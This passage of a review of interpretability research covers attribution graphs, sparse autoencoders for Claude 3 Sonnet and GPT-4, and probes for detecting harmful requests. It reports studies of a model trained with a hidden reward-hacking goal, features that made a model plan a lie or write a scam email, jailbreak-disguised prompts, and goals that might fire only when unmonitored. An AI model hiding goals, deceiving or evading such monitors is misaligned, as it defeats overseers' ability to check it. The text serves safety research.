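Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program therefore prunes the graph, keeping the parts that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then group features with similar roles by hand.

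The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the procedure holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

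### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" shows two main routes to the answer. One estimates the sum's size, as features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. The other finds the last digit, as features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results imply 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

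The feature for the pair looks like an unnecessary step, but Ameisen and colleagues show why the network needs something like it. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and is active only if the total is positive. Suppose that one feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Let p(x) be the contribution of the first number and q(y) that of the second, with any constant included in p. For the feature to be active on 1+4 and 2+3, both p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must be positive. But rearranging the terms gives

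[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature would wrongly activate on 1+3 or 2+4. So the network first needs features for particular combinations, like entries in a memorised addition table.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate largely intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as expected if it had combined the original tens digit with the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into such results.

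When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to do them separately. An auditor who asks a model about its goals could likewise get a plausible answer that doesn't reflect the model's internal computation.

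The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is encouraging because a graph for one prompt can uncover a component that the model uses much more widely.

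However, arithmetic allows a check that other subjects do not, because the researchers could record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before doing so, they had mislabelled several features. For example, they thought a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues worry that mislabelling must be much worse for the many similar features involved in refusing requests. The same worry applies to values, where nobody can list all the cases.

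### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from those successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

One reason for the failures is that the method freezes the attention patterns. When Haiku correctly picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to features active on the letter B. It doesn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that depends on where the attention heads attend, which the method takes as given. Lieberum and colleagues had made some progress on this kind of question by studying heads.

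Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing a computation. In one test, someone used a scrambled mix of capital and small letters to ask for malicious software, and Haiku refused. The researchers couldn't trace why, because almost all the active nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder had probably learned too little from such unusual text to imitate the model on it, and an attacker could use such text deliberately.

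The graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity can explain the model's behavior. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires noticing that these features are inactive, which the researchers did by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

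Finally, the replacement model may reach the same result as the original by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues call the remaining gaps "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful AI is aligned.

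### Automating the work

A computer can generate an attribution graph, but people still have to interpret it, which Ameisen and colleagues say takes considerable time and effort. They tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method worked well enough for all their examples, and they found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone generate graphs for popular open-weight models, which makes the shortage of people to interpret the graphs more obvious.

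AI agents might take over the work of interpreting models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as one of six main directions for the field. But someone would have to check the agents' work, and the natural test is a circuit that people already understand. The indirect-object circuit still serves this purpose. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect-object task partly because the paper's findings can be compared with the known mechanism.

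The indirect-object circuit's fame is a drawback when the investigator is itself a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit and gives head numbers that it attributes to published work. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research. An agent could pass a test on this circuit by remembering the literature, so passing would be weak evidence that it could decode a circuit nobody had seen.

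### From one prompt to every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, while a goal is supposed to shape behaviour across all prompts. The closest thing to a goal in these graphs is a plan for a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line. It then writes a line that leads up to "rabbit", and suppressing the "rabbit" features makes the line end in "habit" instead. When researchers inserted features for a word of their own choice in a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

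This is good evidence that a model can represent an aim and work towards it, though the aim lasts for only one line. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words. A search that found no dangerous goal would be ambiguous in the same way.

Researchers could try to avoid relying on prompts by reading the connections between features directly from the weights, which are the same for every input. But millions of features share the same space, so features that are never active together can still appear strongly connected. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out many of these false connections by checking which features are active at the same time, though this filter can also discard real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive. Their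 approach worked well for arithmetic, but they found most connections elsewhere hard to understand.

Lindsey and colleagues came closer to finding a goal that is active in every context when they studied a model whose hidden goal they already knew. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages when they removed the conversation format.

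One of the supposed biases was a fondness for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed a stronger push towards chocolate from ordinary cooking features that did not depend on the bias features. An auditor could have identified the hidden goal correctly, confirmed by intervention that it affected the answer, and still missed the stronger influence.

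## Sparse dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Researchers can trace a circuit only through the features they have found. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the activations in a large model are sums of a few feature directions out of an enormous number, and researchers have to work out what those directions are. In the toy model with five features, they would have to discover the pentagon of feature directions from only the two stored numbers, observed over many inputs.

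The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for this. By late 2023 researchers had shown that SAEs could find readable features in very small language models. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained SAEs on a large commercial model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and calculates how strongly each entry in the dictionary is present:

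fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

This is the calculation a simple neuron performs, with a list of weights eᵢ and a constant cᵢ for each entry i. A negative constant sets a threshold that the weighted sum must pass before the entry becomes active.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the active entries:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, F is the number of entries, and b is a list of constants. Researchers use the SAE to find these directions, because each one is a candidate feature.

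Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the number of active entries the same, so penalising that number directly would not show which way to adjust the weight during training. The penalty includes each direction's length, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could make every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

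The penalty also makes the measured strength of every feature too low, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose that one feature is present with strength a, and that the dictionary has an entry of length 1 pointing in exactly the right direction. The value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, so the measured strength is λ/2 less than the true one, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. A design called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest entries for each token.

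To measure how well a dictionary does, researchers usually calculate the explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The fraction being subtracted is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

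### Thirty-four million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the network's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They counted a dictionary entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

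| Entries | Dead | Live entries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

Many entries were easy to recognise. The most famous was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers held this entry at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

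Another entry was active on errors in code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model invent an error message for code that worked. Setting it to a negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there.

The entries weren't copies of individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. The researchers also inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random entries by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret.

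To check their labels more systematically, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of each of four entries. When an entry was strongly active, the text nearly always matched its label, but weak activations were less specific. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the entry is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the entry is active every time the concept is present, and mostly left that for later work. An auditor who wants to use an entry to detect deception needs to test both.

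### What the safety-relevant entries showed

The dictionaries contained entries for security holes and backdoors in code, racist abuse, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, manipulation, and AI systems that improve themselves. Raising some of these entries strongly affected the model's output. Setting the secrecy entry to five times its normal maximum led the model to plan a lie to the user in its scratchpad. Raising the scam entry could make it write a scam email that its safety training normally led it to refuse.

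One experiment made the model's answer more honest. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its input, and it answered that it had. A dictionary entry for inner conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers increased that entry's activation, the model revealed the word and replied that it could not really forget.

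Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding that Anthropic had found the model's capacity for treachery and could now monitor it. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying, and stated that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

The examples behind the labels show why the researchers were cautious. The entry for "treacherous turns" was active on passages about online platforms that add advertising once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who might break their word after a confession. A model needs some representation of betrayal to follow such passages. Entries for destructive AI and for ghosts also became active when people asked the model about itself, but the researchers noted that a model might use the idea of harmful AI to explain that it is harmless.

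In terms of the four demands, the dictionary helps someone read a concept but does not show what the model does with it. The builders of a designed AI would have known whether "betrayal" was in its store of facts or its list of aims.

The steering experiments also left part of the network's activity untouched. The researchers split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature's value in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. This is sensible for keeping the model working, but it means a successful experiment gives no information about what the error contains.

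### Concepts without an entry

The largest dictionary was missing some of what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had its own entry depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, and rare elements usually did not. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the dictionary's number of live entries. A dictionary would therefore probably need about a billion live entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

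A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no entry of its own. As Templeton and colleagues pointed out, a model could identify New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Someone reading the active entries could work out that they refer to New York City, but only if they thought to combine them.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" says that its dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of capturing all the features, even in the one layer it studied. Finding all of them in every layer with the same methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. The paper describes this as untenable and calls for much more efficient algorithms.

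Anthropic also trained the SAEs only on web pages and similar text, not on the conversations between a human and an assistant that it had used to fine-tune the model. The researchers still found entries that were active in conversations. But a feature that appears only when the model is acting as an assistant would have had little chance of getting an entry, and such features are where one would most want to look for an assistant's goals.

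### Sixteen million entries for GPT-4

A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described a dictionary of 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. They used the TopK design and trained the dictionary on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the network.

OpenAI's researchers had much less trouble with dead entries. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries died in some of their tests, so they made two changes. They started each entry's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they added a training term that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In the GPT-4 dictionary, only 7% of entries were dead.

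Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error. With n entries in the dictionary and k active at a time, the unexplained variance at the end of training is roughly

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This is easier to read with k fixed. For k = 32 it becomes

L(n) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

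The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows, and halving it takes about 70 times as many entries. The second term, about 0.20, does not depend on n. At 16 million entries the first term is about 0.10, so the formula predicts that roughly 30% of the variance will be unexplained. It also implies that even an unlimited dictionary of this kind would leave about 20% unexplained. That extrapolates far beyond any dictionary the researchers trained, so the 20% suggests that the curve was flattening but does not establish a fixed limit. The researchers also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

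Variance is hard to interpret, so they also measured how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. It did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The comparison with training compute is more informative than an older measure, on which the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The older measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros, which harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute comparison shows that the dictionary left out information that GPT-4 uses, but not that 90% of GPT-4's features were missing. Language models improve slowly as compute grows, so a modest loss of accuracy corresponds to a large cut in compute.

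Some of the dictionary's entries were also unclear. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They also warned that labels can be too broad. Earlier researchers had found a feature active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the label "stop" got a high score for it, even though the feature is inactive for most uses of the word.

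### What might be in the remainder

Interpretability researchers sometimes call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". They can measure its size by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activations, but they don't know what it consists of.

One possibility is that the remainder is noise. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected their error curve to need a constant term, and they suggested that patternless variation in the activations could explain it, since this would be much harder for an SAE to compress. But the loss of performance in GPT-4 shows that at least some of the remainder affects the output, so an auditor can't ignore all of it as noise with no effect on behaviour.

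Some of the remainder is probably features too rare to have entries, like the missing boroughs. Some comes from shrinkage, which Templeton and colleagues believed significantly harmed their SAEs regardless of how many features they found. And some may not fit this kind of dictionary. They thought it plausible that certain features need several dimensions rather than a single direction. They also believed that large models spread many features over several layers, and an SAE trained in the middle of the network can't properly capture a feature that later layers complete.

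The difference between these possibilities matters for verification because a larger dictionary would help with rare features but not with features that aren't single directions. The amount of unexplained variance doesn't show how much comes from each. The small networks that pick the largest number posed a similar problem, because their patternless remainders mostly cancelled out but a proof had to allow for the worst case.

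A dictionary could leave no remainder, or dark matter, and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry at a time, by having a separate entry for each possible activation.

### Whether the entries are the model's own features

There are several reasons to doubt an assumption made so far, that the entries in a dictionary correspond to units the model itself uses, even if the dictionary is incomplete.

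A dictionary's entries change with its size. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting. It may be harmless, as when a vague entry splits into two precise ones, but it makes it unclear how many features the model has for San Francisco.

A more troublesome effect is feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey. A dictionary may have an entry that seems to represent "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a separate entry for "short" also encodes its first letter.

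The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and for "short" are at right angles, and each is present with strength 1. Using two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points diagonally between them, with length √2, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the general "starts with S" entry stops responding to "short". Similarly, an entry for deception could be active on most kinds of deception but inactive on one common kind that has its own entry, and an auditor who had checked the label against many examples might not notice.

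The entries also depend on the random weights an SAE starts from. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights often share fewer than half their features. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. If two dictionaries disagree about a rare feature, a researcher can't tell from the reconstruction error which one is right.

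Mathematically, this is because a method is guaranteed to recover the true directions only under certain conditions, such as when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. If many of them overlap, different combinations can add up to the same activations. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend describing an SAE's entries as one valid approximation among several, not as the true features.

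### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If SAEs find what a model has learned, they should find much less in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

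To score each entry, a language model wrote a description of it from the texts that activate it, then tried to tell from that description which highlighted tokens really activated the entry. In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, especially among the larger models. The SAEs scored near chance only on a control in which every token got fresh random numbers each time it appeared, so that nothing in the input identified two occurrences as the same word.

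A random network still receives real text, in which most words and topics are rare, and Heap and colleagues suggest that its activations preserve much of that structure. A dictionary entry that is active on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

Trained and random models did differ in one way. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. So an entry for "errors in code" that is active on many different tokens and in several programming languages is better evidence of learning than a high average score. Steering experiments are also evidence of learning, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

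In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. They reasoned that these versions should do much worse if training discovers the model's features.

An SAE whose dictionary directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points scored close to a fully trained SAE. Its explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for the fully trained one, and its score for readable descriptions was 0.87, against 0.90. On a test of editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing related facts, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

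However, the limit was loose, since each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction can meet that condition and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to the starting point, so these dictionaries had plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Those are real drops, but both scores are still far higher than one would hope to see from random directions. On a test of whether a single entry can identify a concept such as a text's topic, even the completely fixed version matched the trained one in some settings, at 0.70. A dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some that line up with almost any concept by luck.

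Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of the method, which seems right. The results show that good average scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary is sound, but not that the Golden Gate Bridge entry is an accident.

### A test with a known answer

The same researchers also ran an experiment on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time. They then tested four kinds of SAE, each set to the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

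When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them learned close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, the design OpenAI had used for GPT-4, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, which is in the range reported for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. They missed nearly all the rare ones, the rarest of which were active about once in 300,000 samples.

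The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between features would only make the task harder. Whether or not that is always true, the experiment shows that explained variance can differ greatly from the share of features found.

### A direction too rare to matter to the score

The difference becomes extreme for very rare features. Imagine a direction that is active on one token in 10^8. When it is active, it contributes a tenth of the squared length of a typical activation, which is a strong signal. Its share of the total variance is about

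10^(−8) × 0.1 = 10^(−9)

A dictionary that explained 99.9% of the variance, far more than any described here, would leave 10^(−3) unexplained, which is a million times the contribution of this direction. Missing the direction completely would change the dictionary's score only in the ninth decimal place.

Training would do little to make the SAE learn this direction, which would be active about 400 times in 40 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-4. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need about 100 million live entries before we could expect it to include the direction, roughly eight times as many as the largest dictionary had. Even if an entry represented the direction perfectly, it would have about a 90% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In that case, the researchers would count the entry as dead, and the training term that Gao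 and colleagues added could then push it towards something more common.

A direction active on one token in 10^8 would still be active often in a widely used product. If a service handled ten million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long, the direction would be active about a hundred times a day.

This matters because a dangerous goal might be active only in unusual circumstances, such as when a system detects that nobody is monitoring it. Variance measures how often and how strongly a direction changes the activations, not the effects of those changes. The fixed preference for the right-hand side of the road in Yudkowsky's traffic controller example might do no harm for years.

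A harmful goal may not be this well hidden. A system that waits for an opportunity may have to keep checking for one, so some part of the goal could be active all the time. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal and found that a feature for the reward models' biases was active in every conversation they tried. A rare goal might also be built from common concepts that do have dictionary entries, as in the New York example.

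Investigators can also improve their chances by writing many texts about a situation that worries them, which makes a rare direction common in the data, but they must first guess what to look for. For a concept known in advance, Barez and colleagues suggest that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, may be more reliable than an SAE. Google DeepMind later compared the two on a practical safety task. Dictionaries were particularly attractive because they might reveal a goal nobody had thought of, but if that goal is rarely active, a dictionary is least likely to contain it.

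## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders and its change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of them for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so the team could not check directly whether the SAEs had found the right ones, but it could test whether they helped with a task that was useful in its own right. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the results in early 2025, reasoned that if researchers were eventually going to use SAEs to tell whether a model was faking good behaviour, SAEs should already let them do something new.

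### Detecting harmful requests

The job they chose was to detect, from a model's activations, that a user is asking for help with something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers supply labelled examples, and training chooses w and b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. They call a probe dense if it uses all the numbers in x. An SAE probe uses only the values of a few dictionary entries.

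The team expected the dense probe to do better on prompts like those in its training data and the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones. A dense probe can learn any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few meaningful entries, such as "danger" or "violence", should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. One jailbreak asked the model to play a character in a television show. They also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. They counted a disguised request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

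The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources, and some sound toxic but are harmless. They used two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and new innocent requests, such as repeating a text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

The team measured each probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single dictionary entry did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries, the SAE probe fit the training examples and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team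 had predicted.

One possible reason was that the dictionaries had been trained on general text rather than on the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, which means that the probe would rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one about once in 20 pairs rather than less than once in 1,000. The SAE's reconstruction therefore left out information that the probe needed on unfamiliar prompts, and an auditor who had tested the SAE only on familiar ones would have had little warning of the loss.

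The researchers could not tell why the SAE probes did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. It may also have entries for accidental patterns, in which case limiting a probe to a few entries would not ensure that those entries are meaningful. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true.

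The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. The dense probe was almost perfect, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it. SAEs had also helped the dense probe by revealing unintended differences between the two datasets. In an early version of the datasets, one of the dictionary entries that best separated them was for question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the final test; otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned them.

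Smith and colleagues decided to stop prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs. They called their probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change, which they also based on negative results from other groups. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### More than a hundred other tasks

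A single task might have been a bad one for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions included whether a headline had been on the front page, whether one sentence followed logically from another, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written a passage. The study was not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both.

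The researchers imagined someone who already has five ordinary ways of building a probe. For each dataset, this person tries all five, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new examples. The researchers asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the results on those new examples. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the final test.

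With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeling up to half the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

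In eight datasets, they also tested the probes on a different kind of text from the one used in training, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one task, a single dictionary entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The entry was not active on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge entry in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, had worked in several languages, so an entry's label does not show how broadly the entry applies.

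The study also shows how a weak comparison can make a method look good. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes of this kind beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets when the ordinary probes used only the last token, but on 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token.

One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the classifications from a single dictionary entry seemed to conflict with many of the labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and 25% of the labels were wrong according to the majority. On the mislabelled sentences, the dictionary entry was much more accurate than an ordinary probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. However, an ordinary probe could also have led the researchers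 to suspect the labels, and the probe and the dictionary entry were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

### Steering towards a concept

People hoped to use a dictionary's entries both to find concepts in a model and to change its behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compared methods for both purposes on two sizes of Gemma 2. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope's entries. This should have favoured SAEs, because every concept had an entry that supposedly represented it.

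A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. For detection, each method had to tell them apart. For steering, the method had to make Gemma include the concept while it carried out an unrelated instruction. Another language model then gave the answer a mark from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

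3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as 0 if any of the three marks is 0. A model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores its instructions therefore gets nothing.

The simplest steering method in the comparison is the difference in means. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The result is a direction, which researchers can use as a probe or add to the activations as a steering vector. ReFT-r1, which the Stanford researchers designed themselves, also learns one direction from labelled examples, but trains it for detection and steering together. These are some of the averages over the four layers:

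| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

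SAEs did badly at both tasks, partly because of the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose the best entry for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They say the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection test was fairly easy, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

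The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to verify goals. A direction that reliably shows whether a concept is present may not be one the model uses to produce its behaviour. An auditor who had read a goal's content would therefore still have to show that the goal drives behaviour.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the steering result. They relabelled Gemma Scope's entries using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled an entry with a tag if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA and matched it on several forums, but prompting was still better.

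This suggests that AxBench underestimated what dictionary entries can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of entries and tags that matched best, so their result shows only that some entries steer well. A dictionary may still lack a good entry for a concept an auditor has in mind.

Prompting beat every other method, but this result is less important. Although someone who wants a poem about baseball should ask for one, a model's response to a request is not evidence of what it would do without being asked.

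### Giving up complete reverse engineering

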